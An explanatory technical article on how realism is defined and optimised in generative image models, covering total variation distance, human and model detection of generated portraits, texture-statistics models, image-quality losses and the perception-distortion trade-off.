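# Hand-specified and learned objectives for realism in generative models

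## What does it mean for generated output to be realistic?

A generative model is a computer program trained on existing data, such as images, speech, movement or text, to produce new examples. Its makers usually want the output to be realistic. For example, a portrait should look like a photograph, and an animated figure should walk the way a real body does. To train the model to do this, they need a number that goes up or down as the output improves, and someone has to decide what that number measures.

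Photographs of faces are a good running example because there is a standard public collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), and researchers have tested how well both people and machines can tell its photographs from imitations. The process that produced these photographs depends on people's faces, their cameras, the lighting, and their tendency to upload flattering shots. It produces some images often, others seldom, and most arrangements of pixels practically never. The data distribution gives the probability of every possible image under this process. Nobody can write this distribution out, but the photographs in FFHQ are samples from it.

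The generator is the model that produces the imitations. *Synthesizing Photorealistic Images with Deep Generative Learning* (Zheng, 2022) describes a generator that is a function from random numbers to an image. Different random numbers give different faces, so the generator has its own distribution. Training adjusts the function's parameters to raise or lower a quantity called the objective. Engineers call the objective a loss when training lowers it and a reward when training raises it.

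Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, calls an image realistic if it is a plausible sample of the distribution that captures the process behind the real data. Realism is therefore always relative to a distribution. Theis gives the example of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, which is realistic as an MNIST image but not as a photograph of the natural world. Similarly, a competent oil portrait is realistic relative to a museum's collection but not relative to the face photographs in FFHQ. The definition does not depend on beauty or sharpness as such, so a badly lit, slightly blurred face may be a very realistic phone snapshot. "Plausible" also does not mean "most probable", because the single most probable outcome of a process can be one that nobody would believe came from it.

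The definition is also normative, because it concerns how an idealised observer would judge. Theis only hopes that human judgement roughly agrees. Much of the literature calls the same idea "perceptual quality".

### One image, many images, and a target

"Realistic" can describe the quality of a single output, the match between the distributions of generated and real data, or sometimes an output's closeness to a particular original. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

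A generator that produces the same flawless photograph of a face every time fails to imitate FFHQ, because the real process produces many different faces. Each output could still pass as a sample from FFHQ when looked at alone. Theis points out that human raters, who usually see a stream of images, would easily identify such a model. A score computed on each image separately would be the same for every copy, so it would not reflect the repetition.

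A less extreme case is a generator that has memorised its training photographs and replays them at random. Theis counts its outputs as realistic, because nobody could tell one of them from a fresh photograph. The generator's distribution is still wrong, because it gives no probability to faces outside the training set. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, argue that human viewers do not notice many errors of this sort. People quickly spot what is wrong with a single picture, but they could not distinguish the whole range of natural images from random picks out of a very large fixed set, or notice by sight that a set of images compresses slightly better as JPEG files than natural images do.

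So a match between distributions is a stricter demand than any viewer makes in practice. Judging single images and comparing distributions are two ends of a scale, which depends on how many images the judge sees at once. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026), in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, describe "batched critics", functions that score several outputs jointly. With a batch of one, the critic judges a single image; as the batch grows very large, a suitable critic in effect compares the distributions. Which end matters depends on the use. Someone who generates ten thousand faces to test a recognition system has to consider the distribution, but someone who needs one portrait for a book cover can ignore it.

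Faithfulness is separate from realism and applies only when the output should match a target, as when restoring a damaged photograph or reconstructing a compressed one. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) use "distortion" for the dissimilarity between the output and the original. They note that an algorithm could achieve perfect realism by ignoring the damaged photograph and returning a random natural image, which would look real but not match the original.

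The opposite failure is more common. Zheng compares a sharp and a blurry attempt to fill in the missing part of a picture. The blurry one has the smaller average pixel error (0.0144 against 0.0255) and scores better on two standard measures of similarity to the original, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (32.00 against 26.34) and the structural similarity index (0.9153 against 0.8248). But people judge the sharp one to be better. Its details are plausible but slightly out of place, which increases pixel-by-pixel error more than blur does.

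Blau and Michaeli proved that no measure of distortion removes the conflict between faithfulness and realism in general. When a damaged image is compatible with many originals, there is a limit to how faithful and how realistic an algorithm's output can be at once, and near that limit the algorithm can improve one only by giving up some of the other. Faithfulness therefore cannot simply stand in for realism, although *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) notes that the severity of the conflict depends on the measures chosen.

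### Total variation and the optimal observer

To say how closely two distributions match, one needs a divergence: a number that is zero when they are the same and grows as they differ. There are many, and Blau and Michaeli treat it as an open question which of them best fits human perception. The total variation distance is the easiest to interpret. Write p(x) for the probability that the real process produces image x, and q(x) for the probability that the generator does. Then

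D_TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible images. The value is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same image.

Its meaning comes from a guessing game. A fair coin decides whether an observer sees a real image or a generated one, and the observer has to name the source. The optimal observer knows both distributions exactly and always names the source that gives the image the higher probability. For each image x, the chance that it turns up and the observer gets it right is half of whichever is larger, p(x) or q(x). The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them. Adding up over all images gives

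probability of a correct answer = ½ + D_TV/2.

At a distance of zero the best possible observer does no better than the coin.

Suppose that every portrait is either smiling or unsmiling, and that within each kind the generated pictures are indistinguishable from photographs. Half of the real portraits smile, but 90% of the generated ones do, so the distributions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). D_TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, or (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. The optimal observer's accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.7, or 70%. The observer achieves this by answering "generated" to every smiling portrait and "real" to every unsmiling one, which is right for 90% of the generated pictures and 50% of the real ones, an average of 70%.

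No picture in this example has a flaw. The observer identifies the source only by knowing what proportion of portraits from each source show a smile, and does better with more pictures. Given ten portraits from the same source, the best rule is to answer "generated" when eight or more show a smile, which is right about 94% of the time.

The generator that repeats one photograph does very badly on this measure. Its distance from the data distribution is almost 1, because the real process hardly ever produces that exact image. The optimal observer knows in advance which photograph the generator repeats, so it would catch the generator on the first picture. An ordinary viewer doesn't know this and would be fooled at least once. Theis describes a divergence as the judgment of an observer who has already seen infinitely many examples. Human judges fall somewhere between that observer and a score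 computed from each image separately.

### How actual observers do

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, ran nearly this game with faces. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits, one at a time, as real or AI. The real ones came from FFHQ. Two image generators, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, made the others in July 2025 as imitations of FFHQ portraits. Average accuracy was 85.2%.

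No observer can beat the optimal one on average, so any observer's measured accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, and a more accurate observer gives a higher bound. With equal numbers of real and generated images, 85% accuracy implies a distance of at least about 0.70. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 198 of the same images to 19 models that accept both pictures and text. The best, gpt-5.6-sol, reached 92.8%, which would put the distance at 0.86 or more. These figures are rough because they come from a small pool of images (the interval around the model's score runs from 89.8% to 95.8%), and they cover only two generators.

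The spread between observers is as informative as the best score. The weakest model scored 58.3% on the same pictures, which alone would have suggested that the imitations were nearly perfect. Among people, accuracy fell from about 88% for those in their twenties to about 66% for those in their sixties. An observer's success is good evidence that the output differs from the real thing, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the next observer may look at something else.

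Accuracy below 50% can also reveal a difference between generated and real images. In the first experiment of *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised real photographs as real an estimated 62% of the time, but recognised faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic only 20% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 41%, worse than guessing. An observer who reversed all their answers would have been right 59% of the time, so the two sets did differ, but participants misinterpreted the difference. This does not make the generated faces more realistic than real ones. Under the definition above, nothing can be, because a perfect match leaves every observer at exactly 50%. Accuracy probably differed from the 85% in Kim and Kim partly because the pictures and task were different, but we cannot tell how much these mattered from the two results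 alone.

### Writing the criteria down, or learning them

Total variation defines the goal clearly, but it can't be used directly for training. Computing it requires the probability of every possible image under both distributions, and for faces only samples are available. Any training objective is therefore a substitute for the real comparison, and it can be either specified by hand or learned.

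People can write down what realism consists of as a hand-specified objective. This can be a list of statistics that the output should match, an error formula like the ones that gave the blurry picture a better score, a set of reward terms, or a checklist. For portraits, the list might require that skin texture be fine enough and that both eyes reflect the same light source. Anyone can read such a list and argue with it, but it contains only what somebody thought of and managed to express.

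A learned objective instead uses the output of a model that learns from examples to distinguish real from generated data. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network (GAN), the standard form of adversarial training. A second network, the discriminator, trains on real and generated examples to tell them apart, while the generator trains to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator is in effect a substitute for the optimal observer, since it has seen many samples from both distributions but knows neither exactly. Theis makes the corresponding mathematical point that the losses used in adversarial training approximate divergences from below.

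Some measures combine learned and hand-specified parts. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses a trained network to compute features of each image, then compares the mean and covariance of those features for real and generated images using a fixed formula that people chose. Zheng classifies FID as a learned metric and shows that, in a task that turns horses into zebras, it gives a better score to a method that spreads zebra texture too freely, while people find the more restrained result more realistic. Criteria learned from examples may therefore not match the ones a person would apply.

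Either kind of objective also has to meet a stricter requirement than a detector, which only needs to catch the fakes that exist. An objective has to remain reliable on every output that training might reach while searching for a better score. Theis observes that the weaknesses of such functions often show only once optimisation starts, and in 2024 he knew of no reliable way to build one that would withstand it.

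## How was realism first written down as a list of statistics?

The earliest detailed lists of criteria for realism concern visual textures, which are pictures of surfaces such as bark, gravel or woven cloth and are much easier to describe than faces. Victor, Conte and Chubb (2017), in *Textures as Probes of Visual Processing*, compare a picture of a texture to a swatch that shows what a whole bolt of material looks like. An average over all positions in one picture equals the average at one position over many pictures from the same process. This isn't true of portraits, because the upper and lower halves have different statistics. One photograph of gravel is therefore enough to estimate averages for the process that produced it, and researchers can ask which averages an imitation must share before people accept it as gravel.

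### Julesz's conjecture and the pictures that refuted it

In *Visual Pattern Discrimination* (1962), Béla Julesz, who studied vision at Bell Laboratories, used a computer to generate patterns of dots. He showed people two patterns side by side and tested when they immediately saw two distinct fields. Differences that people could find only by searching did not count. He hypothesized that two textures look the same at a glance if their pixels have the same joint statistics up to some order, which he left unspecified.

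The order of a statistic is the number of pixels it measures at once. The fraction of black pixels is a first-order statistic. The chance that two pixels three places apart are both black is a second-order statistic, and third-order statistics describe triples. In 1973 Julesz and his colleagues narrowed the hypothesis to second-order statistics. Landy and Graham explain in *Visual Perception of Texture* that these can be collected by placing a line segment of fixed length and direction at every position in the image, noting the grey levels at its two ends, and repeating this for every length and direction. Under this hypothesis, two textures that gave the same results should have been impossible to tell apart at a glance.

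By 1978 Julesz and his collaborators had found textures that broke the rule for pairs, and others that broke it for triples. Julesz (1981), in *A Theory of Preattentive Texture Discrimination Based on First-Order Statistics of Textons*, describes how to build two textures that agree on triples. The method colours one row and one column of a grid black or white by coin flips. It then slides a 2 × 2 window over the grid, filling in each missing cell so that the window always holds an even number of black cells. The second grid uses an odd number instead. Any three cells in either grid behave like three coin flips, so both grids have the same first-, second- and third-order statistics as random noise. They differ only in groups of four or more cells, yet people distinguish them at once. The even rule makes each row either a copy or a negative of its neighbour, which fills the picture with blocks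 and bars.

Julesz also found statistical differences that people could not see. He repeated a random 4 × 4 pattern every eight dots within a field of random dots. At those distances, the probability that two dots matched rose from 0.5 to 0.625, but viewers had to compare individual dots to find the repetition. When the repeated pattern contained vertical bars, they saw it immediately, although the probabilities were the same. Shifting the bars irregularly halved the statistical difference but did not make the pattern harder to see.

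Pair statistics were therefore a poor description of what viewers relied on, and Julesz replaced them with a list of local features called textons. In 1981 the list had three entries: colour, elongated blobs of a given width, length and orientation, and the ends of those blobs. Studies from 1978, most of them by Julesz and his collaborators, had also pointed to corners, closed outlines and connectedness, but he now thought that blobs and their ends accounted for these. *Textural segmentation, second-order statistics, and textural elements* (Beck, 1983) reported a separate experiment that also favoured specific features over pair statistics. Julesz had in a way returned to his starting point, since *Visual Pattern Discrimination* had already attributed viewers' ability to tell textures apart mainly to clusters and lines of neighbouring dots with similar brightness.

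Textons were closer to what people notice, but nobody could use them to judge a photograph. Landy and Graham point out that proponents of textons never clearly defined an image feature or explained how to compute one from the light reaching the eye. Textons suited the line drawings that most experiments used at the time, but even there they did not always predict what people saw. People effortlessly see a patch of X's among L's, and a difference in features such as line crossings seemed to explain why. In 1988 Bergen and Adelson enlarged the X's until their overall scale matched that of the L's, and the patch became hard to see, even though the X's still had crossings and the L's did not.

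### Histograms of filter responses

The next models replaced both pixels and textons with filters. A filter is a small template, such as a light bar between two dark ones. A program compares it with the image at every position and maps how strongly each position matches. Filters of several sizes and orientations roughly imitate cells in the early visual cortex, and a program can apply them to any photograph.

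*A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* (Raad, Davy and colleagues, 2018) describes how Heeger and Bergen used such filters in 1995. Their program makes a histogram of a real texture's pixel values and a histogram of each filter's responses to it, which shows how often weak, medium and strong responses occur. It then starts from random noise and alternately adjusts the pixels and the filter responses until all the histograms match those of the real texture. The result usually stabilises after five to ten rounds.

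This works for granite, bark and sand. It generally fails for nearly periodic patterns, random mosaics and textures with more than one dominant orientation, because a histogram records how many strong responses there are but not where they occur. A long crack in a stone produces a row of strong responses at neighbouring positions, but scattering those responses across the image would leave the histogram unchanged. The program can therefore match every statistic on its list without drawing a crack.

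### The most random images that satisfy the list

Many different distributions of images agree with any given list of statistics. One of them simply repeats the original photograph. Zhu, Wu and Mumford, working in the late 1990s, proposed a principled way to choose: take the distribution with the greatest entropy, which means the most unpredictable one that still has the required averages. It has the form

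P(x) ∝ exp(−Σ λ_k φ_k(x)).

Here x is an image and P(x) is its probability. Each φ_k(x) is a statistic of the image that the modeller has chosen to measure, and the sum runs over all of them. In Zhu, Wu and Mumford's model, each φ_k is the share of one filter's responses that falls in one bar of its histogram. The weight λ_k controls how much a high value of φ_k raises or lowers an image's probability, and the modeller sets it so that the average of φ_k under the model equals its value in the real texture. The symbol ∝ means that the formula omits a constant factor that makes the probabilities add up to one.

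Suppose the images are black and white, the list contains only the number of black pixels, and 20% of the real texture is black. The formula then makes each pixel black independently with probability 0.2, and the weight is λ = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the real texture consists of black stripes, the model still produces scattered dots, because a maximum-entropy model is as random as its list of statistics permits. To produce stripes, the list would need another statistic that describes neighbouring pixels.

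The same reasoning suggests which filter to add next. The logarithm of P(x) is a constant minus a weighted sum of the listed statistics, and those statistics have the same averages in the model and in the real process. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, therefore equals the entropy of the model minus the entropy of the real process. The real entropy is fixed, so the filter that lowers the model's entropy most also brings the model closest to the real process. Zhu, Wu and Mumford use this rule to select filters for a particular texture from a large bank, one at a time. The drawback is that finding the weights and drawing images from the distribution both take a lot of computation.

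### Portilla and Simoncelli's 710 numbers

Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, wanted one list of statistics that would work for every texture. To keep it short, they measured how filter responses vary together instead of recording full histograms. Their filters cover four scales and four orientations of a greyscale image. Each response has a magnitude, which gives its strength, and a phase, which indicates whether the filter is centred on a light line, a dark line or an edge.

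| Group | Count | What the program measures | What it captures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal statistics | 17 | Mean, variance, range and shape of the distribution of pixel values, with similar measures for blurred copies and fine detail | The balance of light and dark tones |
| Raw correlations | 125 | How closely blurred copies of the image match shifted versions of themselves | Repetition and overall direction |
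| Magnitude correlations | 472 | Whether strong responses occur together at neighbouring positions, orientations and scales | Lines, edges, bars and corners |
| Cross-scale phase statistics | 96 | How the phase at one scale relates to the phase at the next coarser scale | The difference between lines and edges, and gradients from shading |

The magnitude correlations make up two thirds of the list and address the weakness of Heeger and Bergen's histograms. In a herringbone weave, for example, strong responses to one diagonal occur where responses to the other diagonal are weak. Correlating the raw responses can miss this pattern because positive and negative products cancel when the program averages them over the image. Magnitudes have no sign, so they do not cancel.

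To generate a texture, the program measures the 710 numbers on a photograph and then starts from random noise with the same mean and variance. It takes the statistics group by group and changes the image by about as little as possible to bring each group to its target values. Mathematically, this approximates a projection of the image onto the set of all images with those values. For a single statistic φ_k with target c_k, the program moves the image x to

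x′ = x + s∇φ_k(x),

where ∇φ_k(x) is the direction in which the statistic changes fastest and s is the smallest step that makes φ_k(x′) equal c_k. Correcting one group disturbs the others, so the program has to go round repeatedly. It settles after about 50 iterations, which took some 20 minutes for a 256 × 256 image on a computer of the time. Nothing guarantees that the process will converge, but it came close for all of the hundreds of textures that Portilla and Simoncelli tried. Different starting noise gives a different picture of the same material.

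Portilla and Simoncelli's method requires every image to match the target values, while Zhu, Wu and Mumford's model requires only the average over many images to match. *Maximum entropy methods for texture synthesis* (De Bortoli, Desolneux and colleagues, 2019) calls these the microcanonical and macrocanonical versions of the maximum-entropy approach, terms from statistical physics. The two agree in the limit of very large images, provided that the program is equally likely to pick any image that satisfies the list. Portilla and Simoncelli gave up that condition to save time, and they acknowledge that their results depend on the search method as well as on the list.

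Portilla and Simoncelli justified each group of statistics by removing it. Without the raw correlations, the program failed on textures with periodic or long-range structure. Without the magnitude correlations, high-contrast spots no longer lined up into lines and edges. Without the phase statistics, surfaces looked flatter and their shadows lost detail. Two other examples failed without the marginal statistics. These tests show that each group is needed for some textures, but they do not show that every texture needs all four, and many came out well with far fewer numbers. Portilla and Simoncelli judged the results by informal visual comparison, so they did not measure how often viewers mistook the synthetic textures for real ones.

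### A procedure for extending the list

Portilla and Simoncelli did not derive the four groups from a theory. They started with correlations alone and extended the list in five steps:

1. Choose a basic set of statistics and use it to synthesise a large library of textures.
2. Collect the failures, sort them by the visual feature that distinguishes them from the originals, and pick the group with the worst results.
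3. Write a new statistic that captures the feature most noticeably missing from that group.
4. Synthesise the group again to check that the feature now appears.
5. Check that each of the old statistics is still necessary, by finding a texture that fails without it.

The phase statistics are a good example of how this worked. An earlier version of the model lacked them, and many of its failures involved lines and edges. A white line on a dark background gives a phase of zero at every scale, a dark line gives π, and an edge gives plus or minus π/2, but the magnitudes alone do not separate these cases. The program therefore needed a statistic for phase. The difficulty was that phase changes with distance from the line or edge, and it changes twice as fast at a fine scale as at the next coarser one. Portilla and Simoncelli solved this by doubling the coarse phase before comparing the two. If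 f is the fine response and c the coarse response at the same place, the statistic is the average of

c² f* / |c|,

where f* is f with its phase reversed. The factor c²/|c| has the same magnitude as c and twice its phase.

So a person had to look at the failures, identify what was wrong with them and find a formula for it. Zhu, Wu and Mumford's method chooses the next filter by calculation, but only from a bank that people have already assembled.

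Synthesis is also a demanding test of the list of statistics. Researchers had often tested texture models by classification, checking whether the statistics separated the same pairs of textures as human viewers did. Portilla and Simoncelli considered this weak evidence. Two textures may agree on every statistic and still look different, but such a pair would hardly ever turn up by chance in a test collection. A synthesis program searches for images that match the statistics, so it tends to find these failures. One image that matches every statistic but looks wrong shows that the list is almost certainly insufficient, whereas no number of good results can rule out a failure on the next texture.

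In a historically important test, the model reproduced the appearance of both textures in a pair that Julesz and his colleagues had built to have identical third-order pixel statistics. The two textures differed most in their magnitude correlations, which are still pairwise statistics, but of filter responses rather than pixels. Victor and colleagues note that Julesz's group had similarly suggested that simple statistics can pick up the troublesome features if the visual system computes them on a processed version of the image.

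### The failures that remained

At the end of their paper, Portilla and Simoncelli applied the procedure's search for failures to the finished list of statistics. They drew four artificial textures with features they knew the model handled badly. Straight bars in many orientations came back as curved segments. Bars in different shades of grey lost their abrupt ends. Ellipses became black lines of the right thickness and curvature, but most did not close. Some borders of flat grey polygons became bright or dark lines instead of steps from one shade to another. The phase statistics could not capture these steps because edges of opposite polarity were equally common, so their phases averaged to zero.

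The same faults appeared with photographs, where pine shoots came out curved and beans lacked closed outlines. Portilla and Simoncelli attributed the failures with bar ends and ellipses partly to having no statistic for end points, which Julesz had included in his list of textons almost twenty years earlier. They also had no proof that their statistics were the best choice, and said a different set might do as well or better.

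Raad and colleagues found that the results were generally indistinguishable from the originals at a glance, but structured textures often looked blurred or jumbled on closer inspection, and the program could not recover the straight rows of a tiled surface. When Portilla and Simoncelli gave it a photograph of a face, it reproduced the local structure in a disorganised arrangement. This is unavoidable with statistics averaged over all positions, because they do not record that the eyes belong above the mouth.

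### Taking the statistics from a trained network

This was the leading model of its kind for about a decade. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) then kept the overall method but replaced the hand-designed filters with ones learned by VGG-19, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in photographs. Each layer of VGG-19 applies many filters to the output of the layer before, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

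Gatys and his colleagues also replaced the four groups of statistics with a single kind. For each layer they compute a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of filters:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk,

where F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. The entry is large when filters i and j respond strongly in the same places. If one filter responded to orange and another to stripes, for instance, their entry would be larger for orange stripes than for grey stripes beside orange patches. Summing over k removes the information about where in the picture this happens. The program starts from noise and changes the pixels by gradient descent to reduce the loss, which is a weighted sum over layers of the squared differences between the original's Gram matrices and those of the new image.

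With only the lowest layer, the results look little better than noise. Gatys and colleagues found that using layers up to the fourth of the network's five pooling stages (where it shrinks its maps) produced complex natural textures almost indistinguishable from the originals and clearly better than Portilla and Simoncelli's. The method still produced failures on very regular structures such as brick walls. *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (2016) is one attempt to improve how the method handles structure over longer distances.

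The improvement came with a much longer list. The full version matches about 852,000 numbers, whereas a 256 × 256 colour image has only 196,608 pixel values. Most of these numbers proved unnecessary. About 177,000 gave nearly the same quality, about 10,000 still worked well, and even 1,024 simple averages of filter responses produced interesting textures. A longer list is not always a better objective, because it can become so restrictive that only the original image satisfies it. Landy and Graham report that this happens even with the statistics of pixel pairs, if all of them are computed exactly on a finite image. Julesz's conjecture avoided this problem because it concerned the statistics of the process that generates the images. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) still uses Gram matrices, and sets the number of optimisation steps so that its synthetic textures keep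 the character of the originals without becoming too similar to them.

The Gram-matrix loss, like the Fréchet inception distance, is partly hand-specified and partly learned, because people chose the layers and the statistic while training determined the filters. It is unclear how much that training matters. Gatys and his colleagues found that synthesis failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights, and concluded that learned filters were crucial. But *Texture synthesis via projection onto multiscale, multilayer statistics* (He and Hirn, 2021) cites a later result in which a network with a single layer of random filters, in several sizes, produced high-quality textures. Part of VGG-19's success may therefore come from covering many scales, which it does by stacking layers of very small filters.

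The network was also trained for a different purpose, recognising objects. Gatys and his colleagues trained a simple classifier to name the object in a photograph from the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. The correct name was among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, against 88.6% for the full network. Yet when they synthesised a new image from the statistics of an ordinary photograph, the result kept local detail and lost the overall arrangement. The statistics contain almost all the information needed to recognise an object, but they don't ensure that its parts are in the right places.

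### Why vision scientists still use the explicit list

A vision scientist needs to know what each number means, though someone who only wants a convincing picture of gravel does not. Victor and colleagues explain that simple stripes and random noise are easy to control but rarely contain the features that cells beyond the first stages of visual cortex respond to. Natural photographs contain those features, but in combinations that make it hard to tell which one caused a response. A texture with known statistics lets the experimenter strengthen one kind of structure while holding others fixed.

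*Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* describes experiments that use Portilla and Simoncelli's list of statistics both to generate images and to model what people perceive at the edge of their visual field. These statistics are particularly effective at driving cells in V2 and V4, two areas that process visual information after the primary visual cortex. *The Visual N1 Is Sensitive to Deviations from Natural Texture Appearance* recounts how Freeman and Simoncelli computed the statistics separately within small regions of complex images, then varied the size of the regions to find the size at which viewers could no longer tell the synthetic version from the original. That size matched the part of the visual field that a V2 cell covers, which suggested that V2 computes something similar. This inference depends on knowing which statistics the two images shared.

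Explicit filters also make it possible to prove what a list of statistics will miss. He and Hirn returned to designed filters, adapting Portilla and Simoncelli's projection method to them. They proved that if all the filters are symmetric, their correlations cannot determine whether brightness rises or falls across an edge. With only antisymmetric filters, the correlations cannot determine whether a dividing line is lighter or darker than the areas on either side, so they included both types. Proving something similar about the 852,000 numbers from VGG-19 would be much harder. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) reports in its title that network descriptions of texture do not match human perception.

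## What happens when a generator is trained on a hand-written image score?

Texture statistics are averages over a whole picture, so they lose the arrangement of its parts. A loss can capture the arrangement if there is a target image to compare with the output, as there is in image restoration, which includes removing noise, sharpening blurred photographs and enlarging small ones. Engineers take good photographs, damage them, and train a generator to turn each damaged version back into its original. The usual loss is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels in the output and the original.

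### Why squared error produces blur

Suppose the damage has wiped out one pixel completely, and the original was black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. If the generator outputs the value v, its average squared error is

½v² + ½(1 − v)².

Black and white each give an expected squared error of 0.5, because each is wrong half the time. Mid-grey, v = 0.5, gives the lowest possible error, 0.25, even though the original never has that value.

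The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the originals that could have produced the damaged image, weighted by their probabilities. Blau and Michaeli point out that an average of valid images isn't necessarily valid. If a portrait contains a single dark strand of hair, and the damaged version leaves ten possible positions for it, the average shows a faint smear across all ten.

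Using absolute error instead of squared error removes both the smear and the hair. Absolute error is lowest at the median, which is plain background at each of the ten positions because background has a 90% chance of appearing there.

A score can instead count each output as right or wrong, so that averaging no longer helps. The best output is then the single most probable original. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, with one blank picture for every ten digits. As the noise increased, most of the results came out blank. Every handwritten digit is slightly different but all the blanks are identical, so a blank was by far the most probable single picture.

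### Structural similarity, network features and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) of 2004 compares small patches of the two images instead of isolated pixels. It compares their average brightness, contrast, and structure, which is how well the patterns of light and dark correlate. An extension, MS-SSIM, compares contrast and structure at several scales. SSIM distinguishes a change in lighting from a damaged pattern, while squared error adds the two together. But SSIM compares patches at the same position, so a sharp strand of hair in the wrong place scores badly and blur remains the safer output.

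Network-feature losses replace the pixels with the responses of a trained classifier:

Δ(x, x̂) = ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x̂)‖².

Here x is the original, x̂ is the output, and ψ(x) is the list of responses that x produces at one stage of a network such as VGG. The loss compares these responses position by position, unlike the texture statistics of Gatys and his colleagues, which come from the same kind of network but discard positions. Some filters respond to fine detail, so smoothing it away changes the responses. But the network discards information when it sets negative responses to zero and shrinks its maps, so two different images can produce identical responses, and the loss cannot distinguish them.

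LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, 2018) combines features from several stages of a network and weights them to fit human judgements of which patches look alike. It is mostly a learned measure, although people chose the layers and the formula. LPIPS measures closeness to one particular original, so it tends to penalise a generator too heavily for replacing a patch of grass with different but equally convincing grass. DISTS (2020) addresses this by comparing texture statistics as well as structure. One of its four developers is Eero Simoncelli, who also worked on the 710 texture statistics.

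### Training on the measures instead of checking them

Researchers normally validate such measures by comparing their scores with people's ratings of a standard set of distorted images. *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead used the measures as objectives, beginning with an easy task. For each of 17 measures, a program started from random noise or a heavily compressed photograph and changed the pixels to bring the image closer to the original, according to that measure. Because the original was available as the target, optimizing a sound measure should have recovered it.

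The scores improved substantially every time, but only some of the measures, including MS-SSIM and DISTS, recovered the original image. Many of the others produced an image that looked worse than the starting one. Ding and colleagues attribute these failures to measures that map many different images to the same description, as the feature losses can.

They then chose 11 measures and used each to train networks for four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging images and compressing them. Training mostly succeeded in its own terms. Of the 44 networks, 43 scored better on the measure they were trained on than the networks trained on any other measure. Twenty-five people then compared the results in pairs, and the faults they saw depended on the measure:

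- Absolute error and MS-SSIM gave blurred images, and people did not significantly prefer MS-SSIM's results on any task.
- Three measures that rely on local gradients (how sharply brightness changes) gave ripples around edges. Ripples can have gradients similar to those of real detail.
- One measure based on simple statistics of filter responses gave scattered white dots, which were compatible with those statistics.
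- One measure based on shared information gave exaggerated contrast.

One of the gradient measures, GMSD, also has a flaw in its formula. It computes the similarity of gradients at every pixel and then takes the standard deviation across the image, so a severe distortion that is equally bad everywhere scores zero, the best possible score. GMSD's rank correlation with human ratings is still 0.96 on LIVE, a standard collection of distorted photographs. On the pictures from Ding and colleagues' trained networks, its agreement with people's choices was between 0.42 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. Portilla and Simoncelli preferred synthesis to classification as a test because synthesis can expose flaws that tests on existing images miss.

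LPIPS and DISTS, the two network-based measures, gave the best results on three of the tasks. For removing noise, people preferred the results from absolute error and MS-SSIM, because LPIPS and DISTS sometimes left noise in the image as if it were texture. Many measures meant to imitate human vision did worse than absolute error. The test used only 20 images, and Ding and colleagues had developed DISTS themselves, so its exact rank matters less than the variety of failures.

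### The perception-distortion trade-off

A better measure of distance would not solve the problem, because the conflict between faithfulness and realism that Blau and Michaeli proved holds for every such measure. Let X be the original image, Y the damaged version and X̂ the output. Choose any distance Δ between images and any divergence d between distributions. Their perception-distortion function is

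P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D.

The minimum is taken over all restoration methods, each of which receives only Y. E is the average over images, p_X is the distribution of originals, and p_X̂ is the distribution of outputs. P(D) is the smallest difference between the two distributions that any method can achieve with an average distortion of at most D, and a value of zero means perfect realism.

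P(D) never rises as D increases, because a method that meets a strict limit on distortion also meets a looser one. For the usual divergences, the curve is also convex. If one method handles a random half of the images and another handles the rest, the mixture's distortion is the average of theirs, and its divergence is at most the average of theirs. The curve is therefore steepest at the low-distortion end, where removing the last bit of distortion reduces realism the most.

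The lost pixel gives a complete example, with squared error as the distance and total variation as the divergence. Always answering grey gives the minimum distortion, 0.25, but a total variation distance of 1, since grey never occurs in an original. Tossing a coin between black and white gives a distance of 0 and a distortion of 0.5. Nothing does better than mixing these two strategies, so

P(D) = 2 − 4D for D between 0.25 and 0.5.

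At a distortion of 0.375, for instance, the total variation distance is at least 0.5, so the optimal observer identifies the source at least 75% of the time.

Perfect realism here requires exactly twice the minimum distortion. Blau and Michaeli proved that it never requires more than twice the minimum when distortion is measured by squared error. Picking one of the possible originals at random, according to their probabilities given the damaged image, achieves perfect realism at that level of distortion.

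Other distances have the same problem, though the details differ. When a method chooses its output at random, its average distortion is an average over the outputs it might choose, so always producing the best of those outputs is at least as good. Suppose the lost pixel is white 60% of the time and the distance counts errors. Always answering white is wrong 40% of the time, while answering white at random 60% of the time is wrong 48% of the time. The method with the lowest distortion therefore never produces black, even though the pixel is black 40% of the time.

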